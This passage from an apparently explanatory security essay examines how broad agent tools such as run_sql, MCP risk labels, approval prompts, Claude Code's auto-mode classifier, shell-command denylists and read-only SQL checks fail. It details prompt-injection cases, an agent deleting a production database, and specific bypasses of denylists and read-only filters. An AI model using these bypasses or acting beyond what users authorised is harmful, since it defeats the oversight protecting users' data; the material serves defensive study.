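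The interface can also matter when the authority and the operation stay the same. Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) is a support thread about a volume that a customer lost eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In it, a Railway employee explains that customers who deleted a volume through the website's dashboard had 48 hours to recover it. The GraphQL call deleted the volume immediately and permanently.

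### Harm from narrow tools in combination

Narrow tools can also do damage, especially together. Kurakin and colleagues cite an example from earlier work in which listing the files in a directory, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine tasks, but together amount to a ransomware attack. Even one narrow tool can cause harm, as in a scenario from Dziemian and colleagues' competition where an email agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and the user misses the deadline.

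This objection shows that narrow tools do not automatically make an agent safe. The attacker could still have stolen the tokens if Supabase's agent had used three narrow tools, one to read tickets, one to read tokens and one to reply. Giving the agent no tool for reading tokens would have protected them. Developers who split `run_sql` into a narrow tool for every table and verb would gain very little.

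`run_sql` with full rights is riskier than the three narrow tools because it can do everything to the shop's database that they can do in combination, and much more. The narrow set is also small enough to review. Ignoring argument values, three tools allow nine sequences of two calls, which a developer can go through in an afternoon, while the 160 table-and-verb pairs available through `run_sql` allow 25,600.

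### Refusal by the model

A capable model may refuse to follow planted instructions. Within some families, newer models refuse more often, as Kurakin and colleagues found for Gemini. In the competition, Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better than Claude Haiku 4.5.

General ability is a poor guide to robustness across model families. Dziemian and colleagues compared the models' vulnerability with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to suffer slightly fewer successful attacks (*r* = −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but 8.5% of attack attempts succeeded against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

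More capable models are also better attackers. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 73% of scenarios when the attacker was another copy of itself, but in 34% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon.

A model also has to recognise that an action is harmful before it can refuse for that reason. It may well refuse to delete the orders table. A query for a customer's address is harder to judge, because it is routine if the customer asked for it but a privacy breach if somebody else did.

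The objection is therefore only partly right. A more robust model makes successful attacks rarer, but it does not reduce what a successful attack can reach. Kurakin and colleagues themselves advise against relying on the model's training alone and recommend several layers of defence.

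## Permissions, approvals and logs that depend on the tool's name

When the model makes a call it should not have made, the agent's software can still stop it before the handler runs. The software may ask a person, refuse the call, or cap the number of calls, and it can at least keep a record. Developers and users usually set up these controls once per tool, which works if every call to that tool deserves the same treatment. Here is what four common controls can express for the shop's two tools:

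| Control | `get_order` | `run_sql` |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approval | The agent may look up orders | The agent may do anything the database login permits |
| Risk label | "Read-only" fits every call | No label fits both a SELECT and a DELETE |
| Limit of ten calls a minute | At most ten orders a minute | Up to ten whole tables a minute, read or deleted |
| Log entry with the tool's name | Someone looked up an order | Someone ran a query |

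### Access rules and rate limits

Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol has required agents that call a server over the web to put the tool's name in an HTTP header, a short line sent ahead of the message. A gateway between the agent and the server can then admit, refuse or count calls without reading the message. The name `get_order` gives the gateway enough information to decide, but `run_sql` shows only that the call contains a query, not what the query does.

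Server developers can also copy chosen arguments into headers. Model Context Protocol's `execute_sql` sample copies the region but not the query. Copying the query would not help much, because the gateway would have to parse SQL. A server may also offer different tools to callers with different permissions. The shop could hide `open_return` from an agent that should only look things up, but hiding `run_sql` would also take away the agent's lookups.

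The specification requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls, and Anthropic leaves this to whoever runs the server. If the shop allows ten calls a minute, an attacker would need nearly 14 days to fetch all 200,000 orders one at a time through the early version of `get_order`, which had no ownership check. The same limit wouldn't stop him from fetching them all with one call to `run_sql`.

A cap on the size of results suits a general tool better. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* for Cloud SQL, its hosted database service, describes a query tool that cuts off results above 10 MB and by default stops queries after 30 seconds. A 10 MB cap would still let through the addresses of all 50,000 customers, which come to 5 MB at 100 bytes each.

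### Audit logs

Model Context Protocol also recommends that agents log their tool calls for audit. If the shop discovers an attack, it has to find out whose data leaked. The log of `get_order` calls is a list of order numbers. The log of `run_sql` calls is useful only if it includes the full text of each query, and somebody still has to work out what each query did. Even the text may not be enough, because a query for all delayed orders returns different rows today than it did last week.

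BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large data sets, has a tool of this kind called `execute_sql`. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, it runs any query that BigQuery supports, with examples ranging from inserting a row to dropping a data set. Each query automatically gets the label `goog-mcp-server: true`. An administrator can use this label to find queries that came through the MCP server, but not to tell a SELECT from a DROP, because both get the same label. The caller, which here is a model, can also add its own labels, so an attacker who influences the query may be able to influence those labels too.

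### MCP's risk labels

MCP has a standard set of risk labels, called annotations, which a developer can add to a tool's definition. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines the two that matter most here:

- `readOnlyHint` is true if the tool only reads and changes nothing. If the developer leaves it out, the agent's software should assume false.
- `destructiveHint` is true if the tool can make destructive changes, and false if it only adds things. If the developer leaves it out, the software should assume true. It matters mainly for tools that are not read-only.

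In the shop, `get_order` is read-only. `open_return` changes the database but only adds a row, so its read-only and destructive hints are both set to false. A tool without these hints is treated as one that might destroy data.

Nobody verifies these labels. According to a post about annotations by Model Context Protocol (2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked when the project first discussed them how an agent's software could use a flag it cannot trust. The project decided to call every annotation a hint and to require the software to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. A dishonest server can still declare a tool read-only and have it delete the user's files. For a guarantee, the post recommends network controls or a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can reach. Most agent software, according to the post, trusts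 a server because the user chose to install it.

### One label for reading and deleting

Even an honest developer has trouble labeling `run_sql`. If she labels it read-only, software that trusts the label will run deletions without asking for approval. Labeling it destructive makes the software ask for approval every time a customer wants to know where a parcel is. If 99% of queries only read data, 99% of those approval prompts are unnecessary.

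Google labels `execute_sql` as "destructive". The label is correct under the definition, which covers what a tool can do rather than what a particular call does, but most calls to `execute_sql` are not destructive.

Google addresses this with a second tool, `execute_sql_readonly`. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* lists it as accepting only SELECT statements and tells the model to prefer it where possible. The Cloud SQL tool with the 10 MB cap is also a read-only version, and Google labels it that way even though it takes free-form SQL. Such a label is only as reliable as the mechanism that blocks writes. BigQuery's `execute_sql` was once limited to SELECT, but an earlier version of Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* acknowledged that its queries could still have side effects by calling outside functions.

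Read-only tools can also do harm. The attack on Supabase's server was dangerous because the agent could read the tokens, and software that automatically approves every read-only tool would run that SELECT without asking the user.

The July version of MCP lets a server interrupt a call to ask the user for confirmation, so the server can decide call by call instead of relying on fixed labels. In the release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase says his company's tools could do this when a query would delete data. The request for confirmation would then depend on the query rather than the tool's name, but the server would first have to recognise which queries delete data.

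### Anthropic's review of connectors

Anthropic runs a directory of MCP servers for Claude, which it calls connectors. Under its checklist for developers, Anthropic can reject a connector if a single tool accepts both safe HTTP methods, such as GET, and unsafe ones, such as POST and DELETE. A typical example is "a catch-all `api_request` tool with a method parameter". Developers must put reads and writes in separate tools, even if the description explains which operations are safe. Ideally, creating, updating and deleting should each have their own tool too.

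Every tool must have a title and the hint that applies to it, and Claude uses the hints to set permissions. Read-only tools can run without confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always prompt. With a mixed tool, as with `run_sql`, Claude would have to either prompt for every read or let destructive calls run without confirmation.

The policy behind the checklist, which Anthropic (2026) published in April, also requires annotations, and it calls for narrow tool descriptions that match what the tool does. Anthropic's FAQ attributes 30% of rejections to missing annotations, the most common cause.

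The rule separates reading from writing but does not require narrow tools. A tool may still take free-form paths, queries or request bodies, as long as its description names the target API or links to its documentation. A tool that can read everything in a company's Slack workspace could therefore pass, and would run without prompts. The rule also relies on HTTP methods, which do little to distinguish reads from writes in some interfaces. GraphQL clients commonly use POST for both, and the PocketOS agent deleted its database through a GraphQL interface.

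By default, Anthropic scans a submission automatically and lists it as a "Community" connector. Human reviewers test each tool only if the connector moves up to "Verified" review.

OpenAI similarly requires plugin developers to label tools correctly with `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` (the last marks tools that deal with outside systems or the public). Wrong or missing labels are a common cause of rejection. In the OpenAI forum post *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a rejection in which OpenAI also asks for each label to be justified by the tool's actual behaviour. These rules are weaker than Anthropic's separation rule, because a developer can comply by truthfully marking a mixed tool as destructive.

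### What the 93% figure shows

A "destructive" label protects data only if the person who sees the prompt reads the label. Discussions of approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" without looking, often cite a figure of 93% from Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This is the share of permission prompts that users accept in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked by default before running a command or changing a file. The post mentions the figure in passing and gives no sample size, period or method.

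Users accepted 93% of the requests, but nobody knows how many of the requests were dangerous. If 93 of every 100 were harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would also accept 93%, so the figure does not show that users approve dangerous commands. It also does not compare broad tools with narrow ones.

Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better evidence. It puts the approval rate at 97% and reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. So users do object to some things, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

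The post also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour was being studied. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. Still, the experiment directly measures how often people approve a dangerous command, which can only be inferred from the 93% figure.

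Many users also switch the prompts off for whole classes of commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allows certain shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow everything that starts with the name of an interpreter such as Python, which it regards as nearly the same. A Python program can delete files and start other programs, so a user who allows all Python commands has approved a second omnibus tool inside the first. By contrast, a standing approval for `get_order` would cover only order lookups.

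### A second model that judges each call

Another option is to have a model review each call before it runs. The model can tell a SELECT from a DELETE even though both arrive through `run_sql`. It can also consider the user's request, allowing a deletion the user asked for and blocking the same deletion if the agent started it on its own.

Claude Code's auto mode lets read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. Its first stage gives only a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a second stage checks the same action again, reasoning step by step. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of tools. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to persuade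 it, and text planted in a web page does not reach it directly. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

Auto mode also ignores standing rules that allow arbitrary code, since commands covered by them would otherwise bypass the classifier. Anthropic admits that its list of these rules is bound to be incomplete. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook (2026)*, interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode.

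The published error rates vary widely with the test:

| Test | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | – |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | – |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | – |
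| *Measuring the Permission Gate*, actions the classifier saw | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a set of changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

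*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of auto mode, used 128 prompts that deliberately left open how far the agent should go. Its rates are much higher than Anthropic's because its cases are harder, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. Across all 253 actions that changed something, auto mode let through 81% of the dangerous ones. This was partly because 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviews because a rule based on the kind of tool exempts them.

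In the experiment with testers, the classifier did far better than people. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943. Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The post also reports that Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is limited evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because the average success rate was only 0.09% with the permission checks switched off. The models had resisted nearly all of the attacks without the classifier's help.

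The shop could not simply copy this design, because Claude Code's classifier checks whether the user authorised an action. That user is a developer working on his own project, but the shop's user is a customer, who may be the attacker. If she asks for another customer's address, a query for that address matches her request and would pass the check. The shop's judge would also need her identity and the rows she may see. With the same information, the handler of `list_my_orders` can limit her to those rows in one line of SQL.

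## Why lists of forbidden shell commands leak

An agent's software can compare a shell command with a denylist, a list of forbidden patterns, before the command goes to a person or a second model for review. A command that matches none of the patterns gets through. The comparison takes almost no time, and a developer can write a short list in a few minutes.

Suppose the shop's developers use a coding agent with a shell tool to maintain the website. The database password is in a settings file called `.env`, which they don't want the agent to read. They could copy a denylist that an open-source project wrote for this purpose. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) uses this list as its main example. The list's first rule is `cat *.env*`. The program `cat` displays a file, and each asterisk stands for any text, so the rule blocks every `cat` command containing `.env`. Five more rules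 do the same for `head`, `tail`, `less`, `more` and `grep`.

Most developers would think of these six programs first, but a Linux machine has many others that can display a file, including some made mainly for other purposes, and this list blocks none of them. The list is meant to keep the agent from seeing the password, but its rules match only how a command is written. Many different commands can have the same effect, and a denylist blocks only the ones its author thought of.

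The problem is older than AI agents. MITRE's *CWE-184*, "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", is a 2006 entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. It explains that developers often use denylists as a quick fix instead of dealing with the underlying problem, and that the lists often cover only the best-known bad inputs. A tester can easily miss the weakness, because the usual attacks may fail while small variations on them succeed. MITRE advises developers to use denylists only to detect suspicious activity and, for protection, to rely on mechanisms that recognise good input.

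The entry now includes AI software among its examples. In one, a text-generation service's list of forbidden characters left out the backslash, which separates folders on Windows, so attackers could delete files on Windows machines. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* puts a 2026 flaw in Flowise, an agent platform, in the same class. Flowise ran model-written Python scripts without a proper sandbox, and an attacker could use prompt injection to run their own commands on the server.

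### When a list blocks an operation

To measure how badly denylists leak, Chen and Lin first define what it means for a list to block a command. They treat a command and its arguments as one unit, such as `cat notes.txt`. A deny-rule is any test that looks only at the text of this unit and returns true or false. A denylist is a set of deny-rules, and it blocks a command if at least one rule returns true.

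An operation, by contrast, is a change in the state of the machine. If *s* is the state of the file system before a command runs and *s*′ is the state afterwards, the command performs operation *o* when

*s*′ = *o*(*s*)

Linux treats a program's output as a kind of file, so displaying a file also counts as a change. Two commands can perform the same operation even if they work in completely different ways internally.

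For a given machine, let *X* be the set of all commands that perform *o*, and let *D* be the set of all commands that the denylist blocks. There are then three definitions:

- The list **blocks** *o* if it blocks at least one command that performs it: *X* ∩ *D* ≠ ∅.
- The list **fully blocks** *o* if it also blocks all the others: *X* ⊆ *D*.
- The list **incompletely blocks** *o* if it blocks some of these commands and misses others: *X* ∩ *D* ≠ ∅ and *X* \ *D* ≠ ∅.

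(The paper's formula for "fully blocked" has a stray negation sign, but the text beside it makes the meaning clear.)

Any command in *X* \ *D* is a bypass, even if it exploits no bug and only uses a program as its manual describes. Operations that the list was not meant to block are not gaps. For example, the `.env` list doesn't stop the agent from reading the project's README file, presumably because no one needs to prevent that.

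By this standard, a denylist fails if there is a single way around it. That is reasonable if the attacker has read the list and can choose which command the agent proposes, as Chen and Lin assume. It is realistic to assume the attacker has read the list, because many projects keep it in the same public repository as their code. Assuming the attacker can choose the command is a worst case, since planted text steers a model only some of the time.

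A leaky list can still prevent accidents. An agent about to delete a folder by mistake will probably use the most common command for it, which is the one most likely to be on the list. However, the agent may try another command after the refusal.

### A test of 1,709 lists

Chen and Lin collected denylists for the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. All three check a command against the denylist first and an allowlist second. Commands that match neither go to the user or, in some designs, to a model. Chen and Lin consider the denylist the most important of these checks, partly because of approval fatigue.

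The study took the lists from settings files in GitHub projects. Claude Code lists appeared in 24,453 repositories, of which the study randomly sampled 1,000. It also included 573 lists for OpenCode and 136 for Codex, where the feature was new and experimental. The total was 1,709 lists with 13,332 rules, about eight per list. About 95% of the lists belonged to projects with fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, so the sample mostly shows what small projects do.

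The study covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions, and changing the owner or group. It doesn't count moving a file separately, because a move amounts to a copy and a deletion. It leaves out running code because that has no single effect that a test could look for.

For each command on a standard Debian Linux system, their program, ShellSieve, works as follows:

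1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the command's documentation and proposes arguments that might make it perform one of the seven operations. The command has to do this alone, without being chained to others.
2. ShellSieve runs the proposed command in a sandbox and checks the effect. To test for reading, it puts a random marker in a file and looks for the marker in the command's output. To test for deletion, it checks whether the file is gone.
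3. If the test fails, the model receives the error message and can correct its proposal, up to five times.

ShellSieve applies the same steps to the commands named in the denylists to find which operations each list blocks. It then looks for commands that perform one of those operations but are not on that list.

Since every proposal has to work in the sandbox, the model cannot add a false bypass by misremembering how a command works. A command counts as reading the file if the marker appears in its output, even if it also prints a warning or reports an error, because the contents have still leaked.

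For each operation, Chen and Lin took the lists that block at least one command for it and calculated the share that miss another command for the same operation. The share ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation. It stayed above 46.2% for each of the three agents and above 44.4% at each level of popularity. The most popular projects had the lowest share for four of the seven operations. This is weak evidence that experienced teams write better lists, because only 11 lists came from projects with 1,000 stars or more.

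The full evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, so searching one particular list for gaps would probably cost an attacker very little.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a user's standing rules can exempt programs from the classifier, except for those on a list set by Anthropic. Chen and Lin also found a gap in this list. They identified 19 entries by experiment, including programming languages, package managers and shells. The list left out a standard text-processing program that has its own small programming language and can start a shell, so a standing approval for that program let any shell command past the classifier. Anthropic was still reviewing the report when the paper appeared.

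### What it takes to close the gaps

A developer could try to repair a list by adding the commands it misses. Chen and Lin counted how many that would take on their Debian system:

| Operation | Commands to add, on average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 | 200–222 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
| Delete a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copy a file | 39 | 27–40 |
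| Change the owner or group | 11 | 7–12 |
| Change permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

The list that came closest to blocking file reading still needed 200 more commands. Closing all the gaps in a list would take 180 more commands on average, and up to 603.

The figures for reading may be too high if they are meant to count programs. When Chen and Lin compare commands by the number of operations they perform, the two groups contain only 144 commands, fewer than the 217 for reading alone. They don't explain the difference, but the larger figure may count several ways of using one program separately. Either way, a developer who has written eight rules would have a lot of work to do.

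Adding the missing programs to the list would also block legitimate work, because many of them have harmless uses. To block only the harmful uses, the developer would need to know which arguments make each program dangerous. Even then, the list would be complete only for one machine at one time, since any program installed later may provide a new bypass.

The bottom row of the table shows that some denylists are worth repairing. Few programs can change a file's permissions, so a developer who wants to prevent that on this system needs to add only about three entries. Denylists leak most when many programs can do the same thing, and reading a file is one of the most common things programs do.

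### Three possible causes

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for why authors miss so many commands.

One reason these lists leak is that the people who write them don't know all the commands they need to block. Researchers estimated how well known each command was from its rank in Debian's Popularity Contest, a survey of which software Debian users have installed. For most operations, less popular commands were more likely to bypass the lists. The trend was steep for reading, writing and creating files, but popularity made almost no difference for deletion.

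This fits the explanation, but the test has a weakness. It counts a command as a bypass if the command gets past even one list. The sample has hundreds of lists, so almost every command that can read a file, even a well-known one, probably gets past at least one. The curve may therefore partly reflect which commands can read files rather than which ones authors forgot.

People who write these lists might also leave some commands off on purpose, because the agent needs them for other work. Chen and Lin compared 35 commands that can perform several of the seven operations with 109 that can perform only one. The multi-purpose commands got past a median of 664 lists and the others a median of 281, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.006). The effect is small on the scale that Chen and Lin use, with a Cliff's delta of 0.30. This means that if one command is picked at random from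 each group, the probability that the multi-purpose one got past more lists is 30 percentage points higher than the probability that it got past fewer.

It may also be partly a result of counting across all seven operations. A command that can both read and copy files can get past lists that target either operation, so it would score higher than a command that only reads, even if no author had left it off deliberately. Consistent with this, at least a quarter of the single-purpose commands got past exactly 281 lists, probably because they all perform the same operation and none of the lists against it mentions them. Comparing commands within one operation at a time would be a better test, but finding out what authors left off on purpose would require asking them.

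Chen and Lin reject the last explanation, that a command's ability is hidden, for instance in an option that few people use. They tested it with tldr pages, short summaries in which volunteers describe each command's most common uses. If hidden abilities were the main problem, bypasses should be more common among commands whose summary does not mention the operation. Instead, 40.1% of the commands whose summary mentions the operation were bypasses, compared with 5.7% of the rest. For reading, the figures were 45.0% and 15.3%. Chen and Lin conclude that most of the missing commands are openly documented.

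The percentages alone do not support the word "most". We would expect a large difference, because a command whose summary mentions reading files can nearly always read them, while many of the others cannot. The second group may also be much bigger, so even a low percentage of it could mean more bypasses. Still, the result shows that authors could have found many of the missing commands by reading some short summaries.

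### Guessing what the authors wanted

All these figures depend on knowing what each list was meant to prevent, which the lists don't specify. Chen and Lin infer it from the rules. If a list blocks one command that deletes files, they assume its author wanted to prevent deletion. They argue that an author who cares about an operation will list at least one command for it, and that authors keep their lists short to avoid obstructing the agent. They acknowledge that they would need interviews to find out the real intentions.

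The inference can be wrong. Suppose one of the shop's developers forbids only the command that deletes a whole folder without asking. She may be happy for the agent to delete single files and want only to prevent the most destructive mistake. The study would still count her list as one that tries to block deletion and fails. More lists cover deletion than any other operation, so this could affect many of them. The true share of lists that fail to block what their developers intended may be lower than the study's figures.

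Other limits could make the counts too low. The model may miss some bypasses, so Chen and Lin regard their counts as lower bounds. They also excluded chains of commands.

The study left out network operations because testing them would have required simulated servers, so it provides no evidence about lists meant to stop an agent from sending data out. Sending data out was the harmful last step in the attack on Supabase's server.

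### Parse mismatch

Chen and Lin assume that the filter parses every command correctly, and show that denylists fail even then. In practice, a filter can also parse a string differently from the interpreter, which is called a parse mismatch.

A filter is likely to miss some forbidden commands because the shell rewrites each line before running it. In the command `ls $HOME`, which lists the user's files, the shell replaces `$HOME` with the location of the user's home folder, so the program `ls` receives something like `/home/anna`. A filter that compares the original text with its patterns is therefore checking something different from what will run. The shell makes several other kinds of replacement, and some depend on settings that can change at any time. To predict the final command, the filter would have to make every replacement exactly as the shell does.

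Mismatches also cause false alarms. A filter that blocks any string containing `shutdown` would block a harmless search for that word in a log file, because it doesn't distinguish the command being run from the text being searched for.

Some notation shows how this differs from an incomplete list. For a string *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the command that the filter reads and *g*(*x*) the command that the shell runs. Let *H* be the set of harmful commands, and let *D* again be the set that the list blocks. A harmful command gets through when

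*g*(*x*) ∈ *H* and *f*(*x*) ∉ *D*

A developer who fixes only the list or only the way the filter reads commands still leaves a way for harmful commands to get through. Even if the filter reads every command correctly, so that *f*(*x*) always equals *g*(*x*), it lets through any harmful command missing from *D*. A harmful command can also get through when the filter misreads it, so that *f*(*x*) differs from *g*(*x*), even if *D* contains all of *H*.

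*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, makes a similar distinction for input-handling bugs in general, separating checks that are inadequate to validate the input from cases where two components interpret the same input differently. MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses has a separate entry for the second kind, *Interpretation Conflict*, in which one product acts wrongly because it relies on incorrect assumptions about what another is doing.

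The two causes can also combine. MITRE gives the example of a list of dangerous characters that omits one with a special meaning in only one shell. The list may cover every dangerous character in the shell its author had in mind but miss one in the shell that runs the command.

Parse mismatches are hard to find by testing. Ali and Smith point out in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that each component may look free of bugs when examined alone. The shop's filter could pass thorough tests, and the shell could behave exactly as its manual describes, yet the two together could let a forbidden command through. Proving that two parsers always agree is difficult, and in a large program even isolating the parsing code is hard.

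In a 2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI, ten of eleven popular open-source agents checked text that could differ from the command the shell ran, according to SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks*.

### Rice's theorem

No filter can correctly judge the effect of every shell command, although doing so would avoid both problems. A shell command can contain an entire program, so Rice's theorem applies. Henry Gordon Rice proved it in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It covers any property of what a program does, rather than how its text looks, that some programs have and others do not. No algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property.

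The same reasoning applies to a command filter. Suppose a filter could always determine whether a command deletes the file `orders.csv`. Take any program *M* that only does calculations and touches no files, and write a command that runs *M* and then deletes `orders.csv`. This command deletes the file exactly when *M* finishes, so the filter's answer would also show whether *M* finishes. Deciding this for every program is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve, so the filter cannot exist.

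This matters less for the shop than it may seem, because the theorem allows a filter to be right about many commands, and most commands an agent writes are short and simple. The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine has limited memory, so a filter could in principle check every possible state, but there are far too many for this to be practical. A more ordinary difficulty is that a command's effect often depends on things outside its text, such as the contents of a script it starts.

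The theorem also assumes that the filter must answer yes or no. Programs that analyse other programs get around this by allowing a third answer, "don't know". A command filter can do the same, and it can be completely safe if it refuses every command it can't judge. The theorem rules out a filter that stops every harmful command and never stops a harmless one. The developer therefore has to accept some errors, but can choose to make them all refusals of harmless commands.

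A denylist lets through any command that its author did not consider. A design with three lists at least sends such a command to a person or a second model for review, but the system's safety then depends on that reviewer.

### Fail-safe defaults

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

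One of their reasons was that in a large system somebody will always fail to consider some things properly, and refusing access to those things is safer than allowing it. The Debian system in Chen and Lin's study, for example, had at least 200 overlooked ways to read a file.

Their other reason was that a mistake in a rule that grants permission usually leads to a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a rule that excludes something usually leads to access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If the shop's developers forget to permit a command that their agent needs, the agent can't finish its work and they will probably hear about it the same day. But if they forget to forbid a command that displays the database password, the agent keeps working normally, and they may find out only after someone has used the password.

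## Why read-only checks on SQL text fail

Developers who let an agent query a database often want to guarantee that the agent can read the data but not change it. Suppose the shop adds a second agent to answer the staff's questions about sales. Nobody can predict the questions, so the developers give this agent `run_sql`. Since the agent never needs to write anything, they add a check to the handler that is meant to allow only read-only queries.

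Even a perfect read-only check would let an attacker read supplier prices and customers' addresses. The checks developers use can also let writes through. A handler can require the text to begin with SELECT, search it for forbidden keywords, have a parser determine the statement type, or run it inside a transaction that refuses writes. Researchers have found ways to bypass all four, mostly in MCP servers for PostgreSQL.

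### Text that begins with SELECT

OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025) describes the simplest check, which is in ExecuteAutomation's MCP database server. The server's `read_query` handler strips the spaces around the query, converts it to lower case and refuses it unless it starts with "select", but doesn't check the rest of the query.

Checking that the string starts with SELECT works only if the string contains a single statement and a SELECT can only read. In PostgreSQL, neither is certain. Semicolons can separate several statements in one string. The driver (the library through which the handler communicates with the database) passes the whole string to the engine, which runs every statement in it, so a harmless SELECT can be followed by a deletion.

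A single SELECT can also change things, because it can call functions, which are routines stored in the database that can do whatever they were written to do. If the shop's developers have stored one that cancels an order, a SELECT that calls it cancels the order. PostgreSQL also comes with administrative functions, including one that ends a running query. Liran Tal, who reported the flaw, started a five-minute query, used the read-only tool to list the queries running on the server, and then used the tool again to end his own. An attacker could disrupt the whole shop this way, and could also read other users' queries in the list.

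The flaw, CVE-2025-59333, became public in September 2025. Tal's advice includes refusing strings with several statements and giving the server's login only the permissions it needs.

Akamai, a web security company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found the same check in one for Apache Pinot, a database for analysing live data. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could use its query tool without logging in, and any query that began with SELECT could read any table. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. StarTree, which makes the server, added a login option in October 2025 but left the weak check in the code.

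The server for Apache Doris, another analytical database, had more elaborate checks, but Akamai found a similar flaw in it. The server assigned each user a clearance level and validated every query before running it, but the validator looked only at the first part of the query. The tool also took a database name as a separate argument, which the handler put in front of the query without checking it. An attacker could write entire statements into that name.

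### No forbidden keyword

Searching the whole query for banned keywords can catch a DELETE that comes after a SELECT, but this is a denylist, with the same gaps and false alarms as the lists of shell commands.

AWS publishes an MCP server for PostgreSQL that used such a list. The server is read-only unless the person who starts it allows writes. On 4 September 2026, AWS announced in *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) that the list was incomplete and that an attacker could use the gaps to modify data. The attacker would not need an account, because he could put SQL into content and wait for a legitimate user's agent to process it.

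HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* compares the code before and after the repair to work out what the list had missed:

- The list contained SET, the command that changes settings, and matched it only as a whole word. PostgreSQL also has a function that changes settings, and in its name "set" is only part of a longer word. A query could therefore call the function to change settings that protect the data.
- Other functions let the database server open connections to further machines, including an internal address where cloud servers keep information about themselves.
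- PostgreSQL allows double quotation marks around a function's name. The patterns did not recognise names written that way.
- The check for suspicious comments ran on a tidied copy of the query, and the tidying had removed one of the signs it was looking for.

The first two are gaps in the list. The other two are parse mismatches, so AWS also had to change how the filter reads a query.

AWS had released the fixed version on PyPI on 25 June, ten weeks before the bulletin. During that time, anyone who compared the two versions, as HOL later did, could have seen which gaps were still open on servers running the old one.

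Five days after the first bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a more serious gap in the same list. PostgreSQL's COPY command normally moves data between a table and a file, but one form passes the data to a program on the database server. An attacker could use this form to run operating system commands while the MCP server was in its default read-only mode. The harm then extends beyond the database to the other files and programs on its host machine. The attack works only if the customer runs their own PostgreSQL server and the MCP server logs in as an administrator or with a special permission to start programs. The June version had already closed this gap too.

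Two other AWS servers had similar flaws. The one for the MySQL database let through statements it should have blocked if they contained comments in certain places. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) calls that server's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says the real boundary is the MySQL user's permissions. The other server is for DocumentDB, which does not use SQL. Its queries can be pipelines, in which each step processes the result of the previous one. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026), the read-only check failed to block two kinds of step that write to the database.

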